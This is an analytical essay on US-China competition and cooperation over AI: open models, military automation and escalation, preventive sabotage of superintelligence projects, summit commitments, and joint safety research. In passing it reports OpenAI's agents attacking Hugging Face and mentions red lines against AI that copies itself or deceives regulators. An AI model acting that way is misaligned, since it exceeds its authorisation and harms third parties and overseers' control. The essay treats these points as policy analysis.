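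If Beijing kept its best models closed, Chinese developers could monitor users and withdraw a faulty model, which would reduce the danger that worries Bessent most. But American companies would lose access to cheap models, and CAISI could no longer test new Chinese models without permission.

Bessent's remedy is for American developers to release more open models. This could win back customers from Chinese suppliers and give American companies an alternative with better safeguards against hijacking. But criminals could remove the safeguards from an American open model too, and Washington could not recall it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of frontier models for hacking risk does not yet cover open-source models. A developer that followed Bessent's advice could therefore publish a model without that review.

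## Military AI and the pressure to automate

Armed forces have an even stronger reason than companies to automate work that people used to do, because a commander who takes too long to decide may lose ships, while a developer that takes too long on safety tests may lose customers. The Chinese and American militaries face this pressure in different areas because they have different weaknesses.

China's most serious weakness is nuclear. In 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 in the American stockpile. Chinese planners have to consider that an American attack could destroy much of their force before they could use it. They could avoid this by launching before the enemy's missiles land, and the Pentagon believes China is working towards that ability. But a missile fired from a submarine might arrive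 in 15 minutes, so someone would have to recognise an attack from sensor data almost at once, and software does this faster than people.

Distance puts the United States at a disadvantage near Taiwan. Chinese forces would operate from their own coast, while American ships and aircraft would have to cross an ocean or use a few bases within range of Chinese missiles. Cheap drones could make up for some of the American shortfall in numbers. However, Chinese jamming could cut the drones off from their operators, and any drone that needs an operator's approval to act would then be useless.

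Each side's remedy looks threatening to the other. A Chinese general can't tell whether American drones are meant to stop an invasion fleet or to hunt for China's mobile missile launchers, and an American general can't be sure that China would use a fast launch system only to retaliate.

A simple calculation shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a government thinks its rival will attack with probability $q$. Starting the war itself would cost the government $a$, and being hit first would cost it $b$. If peace costs nothing, attacking first looks cheaper when

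$$q > \frac{a}{b}$$

With $a = 60$ and $b = 80$, the government has to be more than 75% sure that an attack is coming. If the rival acquires faster weapons that raise $b$ to 120, the threshold falls to 50%.

Automation can also reduce the danger. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. One argument for it was that leaders who were certain of retaliation could risk waiting when a warning looked doubtful. In the formula, a protected deterrent lowers $b$ for its owner. So a machine that helps China's missiles survive an attack may make everyone safer, even though one that helps find American missiles has the opposite effect.

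### What is known about each military

The most prominent American project is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. It is supposed to supply drones and robots to the whole military under a four-star officer. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon needs legislation to create the command and is aiming for 1 October 2027. Until then, Project Agincourt will bring together troops, engineers and companies to test new systems in exercises and, when possible, in combat (*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Military Times, 2026). Each service will also set up a component of the command (*Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, Myers and Tucker, 2026).

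Hegseth's main example was Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Despite its name, Autowarcom is largely a way to buy weapons faster. Reports of the speech give no limit on what a drone may decide by itself. A January 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

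The Pentagon also uses AI in command, mainly through Project Maven, which analyses images and other data to find targets. In 2024 an American official confirmed that Maven had helped identify targets for dozens of air strikes in the Middle East, and said people checked every step. Georgetown University researchers reported the same year that an army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the targeting work that some 2,000 did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If so, each person now has far more targets to check.

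Much less is public about China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon" but gave no details. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before its adversaries. Such judgements rely on Chinese military journals, purchasing notices and the occasional news story. In 2024, for example, the South China Morning Post described an experimental "AI commander" at a PLA university that directed forces in computer war games. Its creators confined it to the laboratory. It is unclear which AI models the PLA uses, according to Business Standard's *China Defence Minister Dong Jun urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

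Evidence of this kind shows what the PLA wants better than what it has. A purchasing notice doesn't show whether the product worked, and engineers who write about their own software tend to praise it. It is also unclear how much the PLA would rely on AI in making decisions. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its military newspapers have complained about officers who can't judge a situation, so commanders may welcome advice from a machine. But the Communist Party insists on controlling the armed forces, and it may not want software to make decisions that it hesitates to leave to its officers.

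American claims are better documented but not always easier to check. An outsider can confirm that Hegseth plans a new command, but has to take the Pentagon's word that someone really examines each target.

In March 2026 the Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin responded to reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI. He warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and said that weapons must stay under human control, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. He did not say what the PLA allows its own algorithms to do. His concern has some basis, since Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about fully autonomous weapons.

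### A crisis near Taiwan

Suppose that in a few years both militaries use AI to analyse intelligence, steer drones and suggest targets. An accident could then turn into a war in five steps:

1. **Days before any shooting.** China surrounds Taiwan with a large exercise, and the United States sends ships and drones to watch. Chinese software notices that America is moving fuel and blood supplies to Guam and reports that an attack is likely. It has very few real crises to learn from, so it could easily be wrong. Intelligence analysts have a day or two to realise that the supplies may be a precaution.
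2. **The stray drone.** Jamming cuts an American drone off from its operator, and its navigation software takes it towards a Chinese destroyer. The operator can see that something is wrong but can't turn it back. An American officer could phone the PLA to explain, if anyone answers.
3. **The first shot.** The destroyer's software classifies the drone as an incoming missile. The captain has about a minute to disagree, and he fires.
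4. **The reply.** American software recommends destroying a missile base that could fire next. The base also holds nuclear weapons, which the software's data doesn't show. A staff officer who knows the base could catch the mistake, and so could the president's advisers. They have perhaps an hour.
5. **The warning in Beijing.** Chinese sensors detect the American missiles, and software reports an attack on the country's nuclear forces. The report is accurate about the target and wrong about the intention. Only China's leaders can catch this error, and they have a few minutes.

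The fourth step is plausible because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. The phone call in the second step is also difficult. China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. The call might go better now, because Xi asked for regular contact between the two militaries when he visited the White House in September 2026, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

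People have caught such errors before. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more.

Petrov had a few minutes to think. Suppose a warning system gives a false alarm on 2% of days, and an officer with ten minutes catches 90% of them. Over a 30-day crisis, there is about a 6% chance that at least one false alarm gets past him. If faster weapons leave him one minute and he catches only 30%, the chance rises to about 34%, even though a human is still involved in the decision.

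### Attacking before a rival gets superintelligence

All of that concerns a war nobody wants, but some writers think AI could give a state a reason to attack deliberately. They have in mind superintelligence in the strict sense, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) sets out the argument from China's point of view, and it would apply equally to an America that was falling behind. It needs five premises:

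- Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps by disabling the other side's nuclear weapons through hacking.
- The state that is behind believes this and thinks its rival is close.
- It can find the rival's project.
- It can stop or seriously delay the project by hacking or bombing it.
- It expects the retaliation to be less bad than permanent subordination.

AI Frontiers concludes that both countries should agree not to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang started from similar premises in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), but argued that any state close to dominating AI should expect its rivals to sabotage it, and that fear of sabotage could keep everyone in check. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because neither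 would survive. The sabotage could start with spying and covert interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. They wanted governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer, so his proposal would put his own employer's data centres at risk.

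The earlier formula can include the chance $s$ that an attack works. Let $q$ now be the probability that the rival will use superintelligence to dominate, $b$ the cost of that, and $a$ the cost of attacking, including the retaliation. An attack removes only a share $s$ of the danger, so it pays when

$$q > \frac{a}{s\,b}$$

With $a = 30$ and $b = 100$, an attack that is certain to work is worthwhile once $q$ passes 30%. If the attack has a 50% chance of working, $q$ has to pass 60%. If it has a 25% chance, the threshold is 120%, so attacking is never worthwhile. The case for sabotage therefore depends heavily on whether anyone could find the right target and do lasting damage to it.

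AI Frontiers argues that detection would be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need enormous computing power and electricity. But American companies already build data centres on that scale to serve ordinary customers, and satellite photographs don't show what the chips inside are doing. A developer may also need less computing power than its rivals expect. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5's score with about a tenth of the training compute. A state might therefore act too late if it waited for certain evidence, or bomb a data centre that was only running a commercial chatbot if it acted on weak evidence.

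Attribution is harder still. A threat deters only if the victim knows who carried it out, but a saboteur who fears retaliation wants to stay hidden. Around 2010, the Stuxnet virus, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges, which Iran later replaced. Its designers made the damage look like ordinary breakdowns. Conversely, a developer whose training run failed for technical reasons might suspect a foreign attack. After Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, OpenAI took four days to link it to its own agents, a delay that would have been dangerous if the victim had been a Chinese military laboratory.

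The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on escalation. Nuclear powers threaten to respond to an attack, which is usually easy to recognise. With AI, a state would threaten to attack first because of what its rival might soon invent, and the two governments would have to agree on how much progress was too much. If they disagreed, one could launch an attack that it considered enforcement but its rival saw as the start of a war.

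Some American statements support the first premise. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters after his Asian trip in November that "whoever wins SI wins". Trump uses "SI" for AI in general, but a Chinese planner who took the remark literally would find it alarming.

China's leaders don't seem to accept the second premise, or at least don't yet seem to feel much urgency. They have kept hundreds of thousands of H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong, which would be strange if they expected a rival to gain permanent military superiority soon. This is decent evidence of their views in 2026, but weak evidence of what they would do if an American company announced that it was a few months from superintelligence.

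### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

President Joe Biden and Xi dealt with a small part of the problem when they met in Peru in November 2024. They affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, notes that the White House's account included the point and the Chinese government's summary repeated it. The two governments had held their first official AI talks in May 2024, apparently without discussing nuclear decisions.

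The statement is not legally binding, and it probably didn't require either country to change its plans, since there is no good evidence that either was planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. It also covers only the final decision. In the Taiwan crisis, China's leaders would keep the promise by deciding for themselves, even if everything they knew about the attack came from faulty software. The United States went further in its 2022 nuclear review, promising to keep people involved in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision.

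Russia was not part of the statement. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in November 2026, they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The newer understanding also covers conventional weapons. Bessent gave several versions of it on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Straits Times quotes him as saying the two presidents agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and later said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The last version is narrower than the first because it covers only the start of a large operation, rather than every military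 decision.

Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ notes that he did not say what these would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the meeting differs again. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to communicate and coordinate to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The report presents this as Xi's proposal and doesn't mention military decisions. Global Times' English version, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), follows it closely. In the Xinhua report, Trump mentions "super intelligence" only as an area for cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

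No written statement from the talks contains Bessent's version. He may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment, or Xi may have agreed to something that Beijing preferred not to publish. The second explanation is plausible because Jiang had already said in March that weapons must stay under human control. The 2024 statement is still firmer, since both governments included the same promise in their own accounts. According to Xinhua, the presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and they could put the understanding in writing there.

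### What human involvement would rule out

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The difference between Bessent's versions matters a great deal in practice. Read literally, they would treat four uses of AI as follows:

| Use of AI | "Any military decisions" | "Major military operation" |
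|---|---|---|
| Software suggests targets and a person approves each one | Allowed | Allowed |
| A person launches a drone swarm and the drones choose targets | Probably forbidden | Allowed |
| A ship's guns shoot down incoming missiles automatically | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A system starts a large counterattack without an order | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The broad version is hard to believe, because navies have relied on automatic guns against missiles for decades and wouldn't give them up. It would also make the Autonomous Warfare Command much less useful in places where the enemy can jam signals. The narrow version is more realistic, but it rules out very little that either military is known to want. It would mainly guard against an automatic counterattack, perhaps including one carried out by hacking if the governments agreed that hacking could be a major operation.

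Neither version specifies how much a person has to do. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They were involved, but had little chance to do more than trust the system. The same is true of the captain in the Taiwan crisis. Every shot in that crisis could follow a human decision, so both countries could go to war without breaking even the broad version.

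A more useful promise would specify what the person must know and how much time they must have. Earlier texts give little reason to expect such precision. The Pentagon's directive lets the Pentagon decide what "appropriate" means. In 2018, China told United Nations negotiators that a fully autonomous weapon has five features, including that nobody can stop it once it has started. That definition would exclude almost any real weapon.

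It would be very difficult to check compliance with a requirement that humans approve each attack. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for approval, and a software update could change that overnight. Records of who approved each attack would be better evidence, but they are military secrets, and a government could alter them before sharing them. After a disputed attack, either government could claim that an officer had given the order.

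Domestic law might make the promise a little firmer. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the American military adopts AI, according to Frudd. Neither has passed, but if one did, members of Congress with security clearances could ask to see how the Pentagon was following it. Chinese officials would still have to rely on what Congress told them, and Americans would have nothing comparable from China.

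## Which risks both sides recognise, and what they could study together

Officials and experts in the United States and China name many of the same AI dangers, and they agree most readily about the dangers from criminals and terrorists. They agree less about what their terms mean. The two governments can compare their concerns without inspecting each other's drones, but some research that would help both countries could also reveal secrets.

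### What each side calls dangerous

Misuse of AI by non-state actors is the risk that comes closest to being a shared priority. Bessent said after the Beijing summit in May 2026 that the planned talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to such groups (quoted in Concordia AI, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, 2026). Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, considers this the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Zheng Lefeng, who takes part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, writes in a Brookings essay that the goal is attractive because keeping the most dangerous abilities away from criminals does not require either country to hold back its own AI.

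Experts agree less about remedies. Qi Haotian of Peking University, another participant, wants to prevent specific harmful uses of AI without broadly limiting its spread, because he thinks broad limits could hurt developing countries. Such limits would also hurt Chinese developers more than their American competitors, because Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models.

Chinese leaders now talk about loss of control too. Xi devoted one of the four parts of his July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to AI safety. In 2025 the scientist Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

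The subject has been less central in China, though. In *Chinese AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Concordia AI's chief executive Brian Tse describes a Chinese AI community that thinks less about when human-level AI will arrive and more about practical products. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Lu Chuanying of Tongji University writes that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of artificial general intelligence. People who expect a long series of useful products have less reason to fear a sudden escape. That outlook may be changing, since DeepSeek's chief executive and a co-founder of Zhipu have recently discussed artificial general intelligence in public.

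Social instability means different things to the two governments. For Beijing it includes political speech that challenges the Communist Party, while American experts such as Kyle Chan of Brookings worry about fake videos and malicious rumours. Dong Ting of Tsinghua points out that the two countries have barely discussed disinformation in their AI talks, because when it comes up, one side is usually accusing the other. Yet both governments would be worse off if a fake video of a naval collision provoked public anger and official threats before anyone could check it.

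Xiao suggests that jobs, education and the protection of children may be the least sensitive subjects for the two governments. But agreement on unemployment is easy partly because it has little effect, since either country can retrain its workers without the other's help.

The United States and China both fear depending on the other's technology, but they have no common solution, because the obvious remedy for each government is to buy less from the other. Xiao reports that China's national vulnerability database identified what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. The United States has restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds.

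Military surprise presents a similar difficulty. Qi argues that each military wants to preserve the present balance but also hopes that AI will change it in its own favour.

### The same words, different worries

Some of the apparent agreement comes from vague language. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a speech about AI *anquan* may be about accidents, hackers or threats to the party. When Xi called in July for "secure and controllable" AI, an American might have thought of a model that its operators can control. But Chinese officials have also used that phrase for years to describe computers and software that no foreign government can tamper with or cut off.

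*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) identifies a similar problem with "dangerous capabilities". CAICT, a Chinese state-linked research academy, included hazardous chemicals in an early safety test but classified them as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI focused instead on how much more a model would help someone build a chemical weapon than the internet already does.

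One model can get opposite results on the two tests. Suppose it refuses 97 of 100 direct questions about making a poison gas, which would satisfy an inspector looking for illegal content. Suppose also that it quadruples untrained people's chance of producing a workable plan, from 2% with the internet alone to 8% with its help, perhaps because they ask about one innocent-looking step at a time. Another model might freely recite facts about chlorine from a school textbook, so it would do badly on the first test even though it adds no danger of the kind the second test measures. If the two governments agreed only to "test for chemical risks", each could end up relying on a test that measures the other's concern instead of its own.

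Outside audits are ambiguous in the same way. American companies promised them partly to have their claims checked independently, while an Alibaba white paper presented outside testers as an option for companies that can't do the testing themselves.

### What two studies of the debate found

Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, looked for public statements about the worst dangers of AI. They first searched for the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, then used the results to find further terms, such as "existential risk" and "alignment". They searched for American statements in a similar way. They prioritised statements by officials, senior academics, experts at leading AI companies and people who advise governments.

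The quotations include 12 Chinese statements and seven American ones. In one, computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would by default end in catastrophe. Others come from the technical document behind China's chatbot registration, which warns about models that can deceive people or copy themselves. The document also tells companies to suspend a user who enters three illegal or "unhealthy" prompts in a row, or five in a day.

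This method can show that influential people in both countries have these fears, but not how common the fears are. Wasil and Durgin focused on statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they would have left out a scientist who dismissed those risks. They say they did not try to describe the debate about how likely such risks are.

Siddiqui and colleagues were more systematic. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including regulations, standards, company white papers and the papers that accompany new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. Researchers read every document line by line in the original language and extracted 430 passages, which they labelled using a modified version of AGORA, a Georgetown University system for classifying AI risks and rules. Two of them independently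 judged how far the countries agreed on each subject, then settled their differences by discussion. The main results were:

| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; lack of interpretability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; deliberate attacks to find flaws; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
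| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; trial schemes |

Agreement is strongest on some of the least contentious subjects, such as making software reliable. The sample is also unbalanced. The American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages (85%), many of them from Biden's order. Companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages but only 12% of the American ones, so the comparison is partly between Chinese companies and the Biden administration. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often their readers labelled a passage the same way. They also warn that the subjects both sides agree on aren't necessarily the ones where talks would be most valuable.

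### What has changed since 2024

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which made much of the American evidence out of date. His vice president, JD Vance, soon said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". By June 2026 the administration was again addressing some of the same dangers, now as security issues, in its executive order on models with hacking abilities and a separate presidential memorandum.

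Chinese concern has become more visible, though not steadily. The standards committee that produced the registration document dropped the reference to chemical and biological weapons from a later draft. Wasil and Durgin noted in 2024 that China had not announced plans for an AI safety institute. The following year, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in France, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). In September 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had drawn attention to loss of control and the combined risks of AI and biology.

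The two governments have rarely wanted to discuss AI risks at the same time. When Biden's officials first asked for talks, Beijing's response was "essentially a cold shoulder", one participant recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*. Beijing later changed its mind, but then Trump's new team dismissed the subject.

Chinese experts were therefore cautious as well as pleased when the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries towards effective rules. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted the two sides to exchange incident reports and methods for evaluating models. She said China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington had defined alone,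 and she warned against using AI security to justify restrictions on open-source models or scientific exchange. An analysis by her Fudan colleagues discussed the summit alongside a current cause for concern, a bill then advancing in Congress to align American and allied controls on chipmaking tools.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua proposed building on the 2024 statement about nuclear weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so he wants the governments to agree on more precise red lines. Concordia AI points out that none of these views is official policy, but they influence the debate inside China.

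### When rivals can safely do research together

Agreeing that a danger exists doesn't mean that two rivals can safely study it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest considering four things that could go wrong with a joint project:

- The results could make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
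- They could increase one country's capabilities more than the other's.
- The work could reveal sensitive information about other technology that matters to national security.
- A participant could use the project to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

A Cold War case passed this kind of test. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. A Soviet accident would have endangered Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

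Bucknall and colleagues rate the risks of four kinds of joint work on AI as follows:

| Joint work | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of secrets | Opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
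| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They judge verification research and shared protocols the most suitable for cooperation. Verification research develops ways to check a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Rivals can agree in advance which facts a method may reveal, as members of the Open Skies Treaty agreed on the resolution of the cameras they could fly over each other's territory. The research becomes riskier if it requires detailed knowledge of a country's chips. One side could also hide a flaw in a method that would later let it fake compliance, though publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make this harder.

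Protocols are written procedures for tasks such as testing a model, reporting an incident or protecting a model's weights from theft. They mostly record what experts on both sides already know, so they reveal little.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are riskier to work on together. Testers try to get the best performance out of a model, and the methods they use can also improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A test for bioweapons skills also draws on specialist knowledge that neither government wants to share. Joint tests for false or biased answers are much less risky.

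Interpretability, the study of how a model produces its answers internally, isn't among the rated areas. By the same criteria, it probably falls between protocols and dangerous-capability evaluations. A better understanding of models could help developers build stronger ones, and the country that is behind might gain more. But researchers could study models that both countries can already download, such as GLM-5.2 or OpenAI's gpt-oss, without revealing secrets. Siddiqui and colleagues found that American authors were more hopeful about interpretability as a tool, while Chinese authors more often described the opacity of AI as a built-in problem. These attitudes seem compatible, since people who see opacity as a problem have a good reason to want interpretability tools.

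The ratings are informed opinion rather than measurements, and none of the 22 authors lists a Chinese institution. A Chinese team might worry more about foreign inspectors and less about losing a technical lead. The paper also leaves the benefits of each kind of work for later research. That omission matters for protocols, which carry little risk partly because they contain little that is new. Cai's objection to American-defined frameworks suggests that protocols would be politically harder to write than the table implies, and Bucknall and colleagues accept that governments may politicise them.

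Washington and Beijing may begin with evaluations, one of the harder subjects, since Bessent expects them to exchange testing methods. The risk depends largely on what they share. A shared way of grading answers reveals very little, but a set of expert questions about making a pathogen more contagious could help anyone who wanted to build a weapon.

Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, suggests another kind of joint work, in which the two countries practise responding to an AI failure that one of them might mistake for an attack. Using an invented scenario would disclose little about real models, but the exercise could still reveal how officials make decisions in a crisis, so the planners might want scholars or retired officials to take part in place of serving officials.

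### What the unofficial dialogues have produced

Some joint research already happens without government talks. China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American papers had no foreign co-author. Experts from both countries also discuss policy in unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues.

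The International Dialogues on AI Safety mainly involve scientists, who have included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. In 2023 participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed red lines that, if crossed, would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system and all its copies. In Beijing in 2024 they named specific red lines, including AI that copies itself autonomously or deceives regulators. At a later meeting in Venice, they identified verification as a possible area for cooperation. Siddiqui, a lead author on both 2025 papers, works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises these meetings, so those papers are not entirely independent support for dialogue.

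The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue concentrates on national security and has met 14 times since October 2019. The two institutions have also produced three reports on terminology, which are useful because "dangerous capabilities" can mean very different things. In their essays for Brookings, the participants nearly agreed on a plan for non-state actors. Chan proposed common safety guidelines, exchanges of information about attackers and an emergency line, and Qi and Zheng broadly agreed. Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings supported several of these ideas but doubted that they would be enough, because computers and biological laboratories are much harder to find than traditional weapons.

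Participants believe the talks build understanding. Xiao says experts on both sides share similar concerns despite their political differences, and Qi claims that such dialogues have had "tangible policy impact", though he gives no example. Some circumstantial evidence supports his claim. On 3 September 2026, Xiao recommended emergency contact points for AI incidents, and later that month the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. They might well have done so anyway after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The talks more plausibly influence policy through advice, since Tsinghua's center also does research for China's foreign and science ministries and can pass on what its staff learn from Americans.

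One objection to these meetings is that nobody who attends can bind a government. The scientists asked three years ago for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and none of the main American or Chinese rules requires it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expected that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, even at a presidential summit. If he is right, friendly conversations with Chinese scientists could leave Americans too optimistic about the Chinese government.

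A joint statement is indeed weak evidence of a government's intentions, because letting scientists sign it costs so little. Say an American official thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing would respect a set of red lines. A government that intended to respect them would let its scientists sign 90% of the time, and one that didn't would still let them sign 60% of the time. The signatures should then raise the official's estimate only to 50%:

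$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.5$$

A Chinese official should infer even less from American signatures. Washington has little control over what professors sign, so their signatures are almost no evidence of its plans.

The objection is much weaker for technical work. A clear definition of an AI incident is equally useful whether or not the people who write it hold office, and governments can adopt it later. But even unofficial experts may avoid subjects that would lead them to accuse each other, as Dong's account of disinformation suggests. Xiao also reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to talk directly. She wants them to be able to do so without worrying that it will make future travel harder, and suggests meeting online or in third countries.

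## Why each side doubts the other's promises

If an American official sees a 50% chance that Beijing will keep a promise, the decision to rely on it depends partly on what the United States would lose if Beijing broke it. Two governments with the same doubts can therefore sensibly make different choices.

### How much trust restraint requires

Suppose each government can either hold back the riskiest AI development or race ahead with it. One government scores the four possible outcomes like this:

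| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers mutual restraint, but only if it is confident enough that the other will restrain itself. If the rival holds back with probability $p$, holding back is worth $4p$ on average and racing is worth $3p + 2(1-p)$, or $2 + p$. Holding back is at least as good when

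$$4p \ge 2 + p, \quad \text{so} \quad p \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$$

A 50% chance is therefore too low for this government, but it would be just enough for one less exposed to cheating. If holding back alone scores 1 instead of 0, perhaps because the country has good defences or could catch up quickly, restraint is worth $1 + 3p$ and the threshold falls to 1/2.

Each government also has to guess how much the other trusts it. Suppose the United States will hold back only if it sees at least a 1/2 probability that China will do the same, and China needs a probability of at least 2/3 that the United States will. If China's leaders see only a 60% chance of American restraint, they will race. An American government that knows this will race too, although both governments would have preferred that neither did.

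Trust stops mattering if racing against a restrained rival scores 5. Racing is then worth $2 + 3p$, which is more than the $4p$ from restraint even when the rival is certain to hold back ($p = 1$). This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only way to make restraint the better choice is to change the scores, for example by punishing whoever races.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence were powerful enough to be worth racing for, a state that raced would risk a preventive attack by its rival, an AI it couldn't control, and a takeover at home by the few people who controlled the AI. In their illustrative scores, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0, so a state needs only 11% confidence in its rival.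 (This assumes that their table has the two unequal outcomes the wrong way round. As printed, holding back would always be better and there would be no dilemma.)

Another example in the same paper has the opposite result. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were at least 90% confident of Chinese restraint. Katzke and Futerman would add the risks of war and a takeover at home to the 10%. If those brought the total to 40%, then 60% confidence would be enough. Because the required confidence can range from 11% to 90%, the case for restraint depends heavily on guesses about how dangerous winning would be.

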